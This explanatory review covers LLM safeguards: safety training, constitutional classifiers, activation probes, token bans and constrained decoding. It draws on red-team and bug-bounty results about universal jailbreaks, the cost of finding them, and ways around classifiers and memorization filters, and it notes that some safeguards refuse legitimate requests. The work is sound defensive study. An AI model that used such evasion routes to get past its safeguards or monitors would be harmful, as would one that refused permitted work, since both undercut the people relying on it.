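Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a bad part. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the subject of the request, and a query, which is how the request is phrased. They assume that an attacker can change only the query, that the concept determines which answers are possible, and that safety training leaves the harmful ones possible.

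For a given harmful concept, they list the n answers the model could give and treat its behaviour as a set of n probabilities. The model counts as jailbroken if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. By rewording the query, the attacker can move the probabilities a distance of up to ε towards that point. For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

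$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a + \sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and a is approximately

$$\frac{|E_h| - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

|E_h| is the number of possible harmful answers. The factor γ_s compares training with pure chance. It is the highest density of trained models in the safest region, divided by the density there if all sets of probabilities were equally likely.

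Suppose there are 10,001 possible answers, 131 of them harmful, and p is 1%. Then a is about 3 and 1 − Φ(3) is about 0.0013. If training were no better than chance, γ_s would be 1 and the formula would give a 99.9% chance of a jailbreak, even if the attacker couldn't reword anything. With γ_s = 100 the figure is 87%. With γ_s = 1,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum chance of a jailbreak.

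A γ_s of 1,000 is a modest requirement for training in 10,000 dimensions. Confining the models to a region just 1% narrower in every direction would raise their density by a factor of about 10^43. A stronger attacker raises the bound again, but the theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger for a real model. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore stronger than the formula supports.

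The proposed remedy is useful whether or not the theorem applies. When a prompt is harmful, the usual drift penalty keeps the trained model close to reference answers that may be harmful too. Su and colleagues replace the harmful prompt x with a safer version x_s, but only when they consult the reference model. The ideal result becomes

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

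They made x_s by putting a sentence asking for ethical answers in front of x. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with and without this change on 11 kinds of test, including plain requests.

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
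| DPO with safer reference prompts | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The change adds no computation to training and lowered the attacks' average success rate on both benchmarks, but it made the model slightly less helpful than standard DPO did. Adding the same sentence to every prompt, including harmless ones, made the model less safe. The attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time on HarmBench, and the new formula, like the original, doesn't reduce the probability of any harmful answer to zero.

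## Tests of deployed models, with and without added classifiers

Most commercial chatbots combine a safety-trained model with classifiers that block some prompts and answers. Harmful text reaches an outside tester only if both fail. When a tester sees none, the model may have refused or a classifier may have stopped the answer, so a good score for a commercial product doesn't show that training alone was enough.

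### Results without classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports several tests of Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, with its classifiers switched off. Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 4.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It also refused fewer harmless biology prompts, 1.1% compared with 8.3%. A developer with other safeguards can accept more unsafe answers from the model in exchange for fewer refusals of harmless prompts, so these scores may understate what training could achieve on its own.

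OpenAI also had Sol write new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations. An automated grader found that about 8.6 answers in 100,000 broke the company's harassment policy. Such answers are rare in ordinary use even without classifiers, partly because few users ask for them. But if Sol answered all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, it would produce about 215,000 of them a day.

Neither test involves someone who keeps trying to defeat the model. In a third test, also without classifiers, simulated attackers adapted their approach over a whole conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI is still changing the test and treats the results as a rough guide.

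### How classifiers screen prompts and answers

An input classifier labels the user's prompt, and an output classifier labels the model's answer. Commercial services need an output classifier that works while the model is still writing, because otherwise users would see nothing until the answer was complete.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic built both kinds of classifier. They begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (not the document of the same name that guides Claude's own behaviour). Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A model not trained to refuse then writes example prompts and answers for each category. Other programs translate, reword and disguise these examples, and add jailbreak attempts. The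 researchers then train language models on the results to serve as the classifiers. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. For an example answer with tokens $t_1 \dots t_T$ and a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

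$$\lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum adds a penalty for each position in the answer. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum. The first term measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets that term's weight.

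A program stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold, and can't restart it if the estimate later falls. Towards the end of training, Sharma and colleagues therefore replace each token's estimate with the highest one so far.

In the toy model, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier scores "sure" at 0.4 and "sure recipe" at 0.9. The user then sees only "sure". The model still gives "sure recipe" a positive probability, but the system as a whole gives it zero. This holds only for texts that the classifier flags.

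### Training alone against training plus classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with and without added classifiers. They used 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts relied on methods that the classifiers had not seen in training, and they had removed prompts that failed even against a model with no training to refuse. With safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when classifiers were added. No single method got answers to all ten questions from the model with classifiers.

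The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the amount of computation by 23.7%.

A second comparison used a random tenth of the prompts from a competition to break an earlier version of the system.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
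|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts failed even against the unprotected model, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Of the attacks that worked on the unprotected model, training stopped about one in eight, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest.

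The comparisons somewhat favor the classifiers, which had been trained on many disguised requests on exactly the subject of the test, while the model's training had to cover every subject and keep the model helpful. Han and colleagues trained small models on disguised requests, and those models resisted nearly all of an adaptive attacker's attempts without a classifier. Part of the classifiers' advantage may therefore come from their training data rather than from being separate models.

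In the competition, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six.

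That version of the system also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A later version covering the same subjects wrongly refused about 1.74% and blocked more of the sampled attacks. But the participants had not designed their attacks against the later version, so its advantage is uncertain.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. After the output classifier correctly flagged an answer, the surrounding program let through up to 128 more tokens before acting on the flag. By Chiu's figures, that is enough for 80 to 90 English words.

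### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic continued to test this design and found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 prompts (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A weakness counted as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and participants needed 27 hours on average to find one of these four.

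Some answers looked harmless unless the reader also knew the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the older classifiers, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

Their solution was to screen everything with a cheap classifier and pass only suspicious conversations to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only triggers a closer check. In the final system, the cheap stage is a linear probe, which computes

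$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is a list of the protected model's internal activations at token t, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

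A single unusual token could set off a false alarm, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are, so their combined score is more accurate than either score alone.

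| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Prompts tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

*Costs are for the classifiers only, with the earlier design as 100%*

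The final design uses far less compute than the earlier one. If the earlier design still added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%. Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% when they tested the earlier design themselves.

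The improvement in safety is also less certain than the table suggests. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 prompts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed between rounds.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. They had also found none against the version with two separate classifiers. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, so the programme's result depended on who was testing and what tools they had.

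Getting past classifiers can make a model's answers worse. One attack on the earlier design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that weaken the answers less, and OpenAI has since found one for its own model.

### GPT-5.6 with its classifiers on

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. In Sol and the mid-sized Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the answer pauses until another check clears or blocks it. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's rules decides whether to block them.

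On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitoring caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. For cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught 74.9% and the check on answers caught 79.8%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss only about 5%, but the overall system missed 19.4%. Assuming the overall figure counts cases caught by either check, the two must mostly miss the same cases. Adding another layer can therefore help much less than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

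OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With blocking on, Sol at first solved 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak, but this fell to 0% after OpenAI improved its safeguards.

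This result shows that the safeguards around the model can make a large difference. It provides little evidence about training, because Sol would apparently attempt the tasks without a jailbreak when blocking was off. The 0% applies to one known attack that OpenAI had specifically worked to stop.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had more success. According to OpenAI, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks of finding and exploiting software flaws, and they seemed to leave the model's skills intact. The testers could see the exact rules, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which an ordinary attacker would not see. OpenAI worked to counter each reported jailbreak before release, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

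The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### How long experts need

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The expert used a publicly known weakness for the first system but had to develop a new method for the second.

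The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, even in the same model. It credits the progress to several changes, including better safety training, monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known weaknesses. The 40-fold increase therefore doesn't show how much training and classifiers each contributed.

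More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that how well safeguards work depends mainly on the effort developers put into them.

Models that anyone can download remain especially hard to protect, because users can remove the classifiers and, as the institute found, cheaply undo the refusal training. In a public tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, downloadable models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a test that stops after one attempt can overstate how well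 they work.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures safety by the price of an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of four companies' flagship models in mid-2026. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

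The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. To save resources, each attack was first tried on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of those in an area, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

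FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a minimum cost for the two models that withstood every attack.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
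| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

Universal jailbreaks may still exist despite the two zeros. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. Out of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert-designed attacks provide further evidence, but they are not a random sample, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

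The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a check against human judgements. If it missed them at the same rate for every attack, an attack that truly worked 75% of the time would score only about 58%. An attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed jailbreaks but don't expect this to change the ranking.

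They also left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which can work better against well-defended models but cost more to run. The $14,000 is a lower limit for one kind of search, and another kind could be cheaper. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the method matters. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round before release, but FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the released model found none.

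Timm and colleagues link the strong results for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the models also differ in their training and an outside tester can't switch off a company's classifiers to test the model without them.

A newer model may not be safer in every area. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they included about as many universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

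The leaderboard also doesn't count unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Both of the strongest models block some legitimate work. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this can hinder harmless users. OpenAI lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. SecurityBrief UK reports that Claude Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier Claude models, so its classifiers can block harmless prompts whose purpose is unclear.

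### Rating individual jailbreaks

Some universal jailbreaks are far more dangerous than others, which a simple count doesn't show. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

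| What the score measures | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one specific task or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

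Capability gain and scope determine how severe a jailbreak is, and the other two scores determine how likely someone is to use it. The sum of the four scores gives an overall rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. Because capability gain is measured against existing tools, the same jailbreak may score lower in a few years, when those tools have improved.

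The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the system yet. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after its withdrawal.

The ratings describe jailbreaks rather than models, so they don't measure how often a model fails or whether its training or its classifiers caused the failure. But they could help readers interpret results like the UK AI Security Institute's. Its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol worked on demanding tasks and seemed to preserve the model's skills, so they would score high for capability gain. They would probably score low for ease of discovery, because the testers found them using access that ordinary attackers don't have.

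## Banning tokens before they are sampled

A list of forbidden tokens is a simpler safeguard than a classifier because it doesn't require judging whether a text is harmful. At every step, a program removes the listed tokens from the options before it samples the next token.

### How a mask works

The model computes its logits as usual. The program then adds a number $m_i$ to each logit, which is minus infinity for a token on the list and 0 for any other, and applies the softmax to the result:

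$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + m_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + m_j}}$$

These added numbers are the mask. A listed token gets a probability of exactly zero, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. The other probabilities must still add up to 1, so they all grow by the same factor.

A toy model has five tokens: "recipe", "sorry", "rec", "ipe" and the end marker. A user asks it for a poison recipe, and its operator wants to stop it from generating the token "recipe". The table compares a ban on that token with a bias, which adds a finite number (here −5) to the token's logit.

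| First token | Logit | Unchanged | Bias of −5 on "recipe" | Ban on "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | 4 | 69.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| sorry | 3 | 25.5% | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| rec | 1 | 3.5% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| end marker | 0 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| ipe | −1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A bias of b multiplies the odds of sampling the token by e^b. In the example, the odds of "recipe" fall from more than 2 to 1 in favour to about 66 to 1 against. OpenAI's API has accepted biases between −100 and 100. A bias of −100 multiplies the odds by about 4 × 10^−44, which effectively bans the token for any ordinary logits, though OpenAI says on its help page only that it "will in most cases block" the token.

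A prompt can overcome a weaker bias. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that suppresses phrases language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Its "soft ban" multiplies a token's probability by 10^(−10s), where the operator sets s between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, s is 0.2 and a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99% and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.05%. The soft ban cuts "Tapestry" to 0.99%, still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The program also drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, which removes "Mural" and makes "Tapestry" certain.

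With s set to 0.4, the tool removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. Paech and colleagues want this behaviour, since a user who asks about tapestries should get the word. It would be useless as a safety measure, because a user could lift the restriction by asking for the forbidden text.

Telling a model to avoid a word is even less reliable. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that naming a forbidden word in the prompt sometimes makes the model more likely to produce it.

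### What a ban guarantees

If the program applies the mask at every step, the listed tokens never appear, whatever the prompt or vocabulary size and however the model was trained, if at all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that this kind of guarantee covers what the program can emit, but not whether the result is correct.

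A mask can also leave the program with no token to sample if top-k sampling runs first and the mask then removes every token that survived. *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) kept GPT-2's 200 most likely tokens at each step and masked those that didn't fit the format of a decimal number. Generation hit a dead end about 43% of the time. The paper's remedy is to step back one token, ban the choice that led to the dead end, and continue.

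### From tokens to words

Banning a token doesn't ban the word it spells, because the model can still spell the word with other tokens. In the toy model, suppose "ipe" follows "rec" 90% of the time. Without a ban, the model opens its answer with the word "recipe" 72.4% of the time, 69.3% as one token and 3.1% as two. Banning the single token "recipe" lowers the total to 10.1%, all of it from the two-token spelling. The probability of that spelling more than triples because "rec" receives a share of the probability that "recipe" loses.

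Models sometimes write the same word with different tokens, even when nobody is trying to get around a ban. In more than 11,000 trials, *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" became "un", "bel" and "ievable". Many words also have two single-token forms, one with a leading space and one without, so a ban list that contains only one misses the other.

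A developer who wants to ban a word therefore has to ban the string of characters. A common shortcut is to mask only the token that would complete the word's standard tokenisation, but this misses all the other tokenisations. A complete check appends each candidate token to the text so far and masks every candidate that would complete the forbidden string. In the toy model, it would mask "ipe" after "rec". The string "recipe" then has probability zero for every prompt.

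But the answer now contains the fragment "rec", and the model has to continue from there. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding-Level Taboo* that models cope badly with interference inside words. They gave models school mathematics problems and masked the two most likely tokens at every step in the middle of a word. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma 3 12B got 1% of the problems right, compared with 81% under a stronger intervention applied only at the starts of words. A ban list interferes far less often, so it would do less damage.

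Banning the word's first token avoids the fragment but also blocks harmless words. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which may consist of "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks every other word that starts with that token.

A list that also tries to cover plurals, other inflections and alternative spellings grows quickly. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. The study used 194 Italian cards to compare several ways of enforcing the rule, including a fixed mask that banned any token sharing a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word.

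| Gemma 3 4B | Used a forbidden word | Used only a related form |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.1% | 12.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Fixed mask | 0% | 0% |

*Share of descriptions*

The mask banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. For one card it banned 2,171, because a forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the mask blocked everything that began like them. The count of zero violations for related forms may also have missed some, because Candussio and colleagues used the same software to find stems when they built the mask and when they counted violations. If the software doesn't recognise a related form, the mask won't block it and the count won't include it.

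### Backtracking over whole phrases

Backtracking avoids both the fragments and the blocked harmless words. The program lets the model write freely and checks the text as it grows. When a complete forbidden phrase appears, the program deletes it and makes its first token less likely at that position only, so "cat" stays available everywhere else. It then samples again from that position.

Paech and colleagues compared the backtracking program with plain token bans on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases. Gemma 3 12B wrote 1,000 stories under each condition, and GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. Token bans for 8,000 patterns lowered the score from the unrestricted model's 67.8 to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The backtracking program removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model's.

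Each return to an earlier point slows generation because the tokens written since are wasted, and with large lists this can happen hundreds of times in one text. The number of tokens generated per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few uses need such long lists.

They also trained the model to avoid the same patterns, which allows a direct comparison between training and a rule applied during generation. Their own training method, which adjusts only the token at which a banned phrase would begin, reduced the patterns by 92% for the shortest list and 83% for the longest, with almost no loss of quality. Direct preference optimisation reduced them by 81% to 82% and lowered the writing score to between 55 and 63. Backtracking during generation removed all of them.

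That zero is a test result, and becomes a hard guarantee only if the program never allows a banned phrase. The settings that Paech and colleagues publish for producing training data allow a banned phrase when the sampler finds no plausible alternative. Candussio and colleagues tried a stricter kind of backtracking in their Taboo experiment. Gemma broke no rules, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning used a forbidden word in 1% of its descriptions, or about two of the 194.

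### Harm without a listed word

The results change when the aim is to prevent a kind of content instead of a list of strings. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test on GPT-2, which has no safety training. GPT-2 continued each of 100,000 half-sentences from the web 25 times, and an automated toxicity detector scored the continuations. One version of the model had a filter that masked any token completing a word on a public list of slurs and swear words. Another had no filter but was trained further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents.

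| GPT-2 | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 88% |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |

*Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25*

Training worked much better than the word filter against toxicity, the reverse of the result for overused phrases. In the overused-phrase experiment, the list defined success, so a program that enforced it couldn't fail, but no such list defines toxicity. The filter did worse even though the toxicity detector tends to rely on swear words, which should have favoured it.

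Copying is a harder test for this explanation, because the forbidden texts are known in advance. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a program meant to stop models from reproducing passages of their training data. At each step, if the next token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the training data, the program set that token's probability to zero.

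The training data filled about 800 gigabytes, too much to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored the sequences in a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that isn't there. An error could block a harmless token, but the filter was guaranteed never to let a stored sequence through.

They tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters. Each model received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and wrote the next 50. The filter made the continuations much less similar to the originals on average, but some were still close copies. In these, the models had changed a spelling, a space or a punctuation mark, or written "&" for "and", then continued copying. The filter permits this because changing every tenth token breaks every ten-token match, so a 50-token continuation can keep 45 of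 the original tokens and still pass.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar filter for public code, and Ippolito and colleagues found near copies in its output too. For 0.16% of their GPT-Neo test passages, filtering made the continuation noticeably more similar to the original.

The models that produced these near copies had not been told to avoid the filter. Blocking the most likely token moves probability to the next most likely, which often means the same thing. In the Taboo experiment, people guessed the word from 38% of the descriptions written under a mask or backtracking, and from 23% of those written under an instruction. These percentages match 24 of 63 descriptions and 15 of 64, so the difference could be chance, but the restrictions didn't stop the descriptions from conveying the word. About 6% of the descriptions written under these restrictions switched to another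 language, where an Italian word list has little effect.

More capable models may get around blocked tokens more easily. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked the most likely token at the start of every word, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 32B still solved 93% of the mathematics problems it could normally solve. With the top eight blocked, it solved 74%. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved only 6% of the problems it could normally solve when one token was blocked. The trend wasn't perfectly regular, and the test measured arithmetic, so it is only indirect evidence about harmful text. But it suggests a word list may become less effective as models improve.

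### Where bans work

By contrast, nearly every program the models wrote under the same intervention failed its tests, because a keyword such as "return" has no synonym. Bans are effective where no other token or string can replace the banned one.

Control tokens are the clearest case. They carry instructions for the surrounding software, such as the marker that ends an answer, and the software typically reacts to the token's number, not its meaning. OpenAI's documentation uses the end marker as its example of a ban. If a developer blocks that token, the model can't end its answer and writes until it reaches the length limit. A developer can also block a marker that would start a call to an outside tool, or the under-trained tokens that make some models behave erratically.

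A string ban can also keep a fixed string, such as a password or a customer's account number, out of an answer. It guarantees only that the exact string won't appear. The model could still give the password with a space in the middle or describe it character by character. Keeping the secret out of the prompt and the training data, where possible, protects it much better.

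## Grammars and automata that constrain the whole output

A ban list specifies what a text may not contain, whereas in constrained decoding someone specifies every text the system may produce and a program blocks everything else. Developers often use constrained decoding to make a model write valid database queries or data files. Computer scientists call a set of permitted texts a formal language, whether it contains English sentences or strings of digits.

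Partway through an answer, the program has to know whether the text so far can still become a permitted one. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, call such a text completable:

$$u \text{ is completable} \iff uv \in \mathcal{L} \text{ for some continuation } v$$

Here u is the text so far and 𝓛 is the set of permitted texts. The procedure that checks this is the monitor. Generation then repeats four steps:

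1. The model computes its logits for the next token.
2. For each token, the monitor checks whether the text would still be completable with that token added.
3. A mask removes the tokens that fail. The end marker passes only if the text so far is itself permitted.
4. The program samples one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

The program must compute a new mask at every step, because a token that is legal now may be illegal at the next one. To save time, it can sample a token first and check only that one, then try another if it fails. When Nagy and colleagues had models write code this way, 96.4% of the tokens passed on the first attempt.

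### A small automaton

The simplest way to define a formal language is with a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states joined by arrows labeled with symbols. The automaton begins in the start state and, for each symbol it reads, follows a matching arrow to the next state. It permits a text if it can finish reading in a state marked as accepting.

Suppose a parcel company wants its chatbot to answer only "yes", "no" or "in N days", where N is a whole number. An automaton with four states can enforce this rule, with "Done" as its accepting state.

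| State | Permitted next token | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | yes, no | Done |
| Start | in | Number |
| Number | any digit | Unit |
| Unit | any digit | Unit |
| Unit | days | Done |
| Done | end marker | – |

A customer asks when a parcel will arrive. For the first token, the model gives "your" a probability of 60%, "in" 20%, "yes" 10% and "no" 5%. The mask removes "your" and everything else that the start state doesn't permit, which leaves "in" at 57%, "yes" at 29% and "no" at 14%. The program samples "in" and moves to the Number state. The most probable token there is "about", but the state permits only digits, and the program samples "3". The next state permits "days" but not "hours". After "days", only the end marker remains, so the model can't add anything else.

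This automaton reads whole tokens, but practical systems usually define the language over characters and check the characters that each token would add, so "ye" followed by "s" counts as "yes". This avoids the weakness of token bans, where a forbidden word can still be spelled with other tokens.

### Grammars for nested text

A finite automaton can't check that every opening bracket has a closing one if brackets may be nested to any depth, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can do this. It consists of rules for replacing symbols, and it permits a text if the rules can turn a start symbol into that text, with no replaceable symbols left.

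For example, let the start symbol be S, with one rule that replaces S with (S) and another that deletes it. Using the first rule twice and then the second gives

$$S \Rightarrow (S) \Rightarrow ((S)) \Rightarrow (())$$

No sequence of replacements gives "(()". After "((", the monitor would permit either kind of bracket but not the end marker. Grammars of this type describe the syntax of most programming languages and of JSON, a common format for exchanging data.

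Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars that permit exactly the same texts produce the same mask at every step, though not necessarily at the same speed. One of their grammars builds strings of a's and b's one letter at a time, and the work per token stays constant. Another builds the same strings by joining shorter ones, so a program that records every way of splitting the text must add t(t − 1)/2 entries at token t, or 4,950 at the hundredth token.

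### Soundness and completeness

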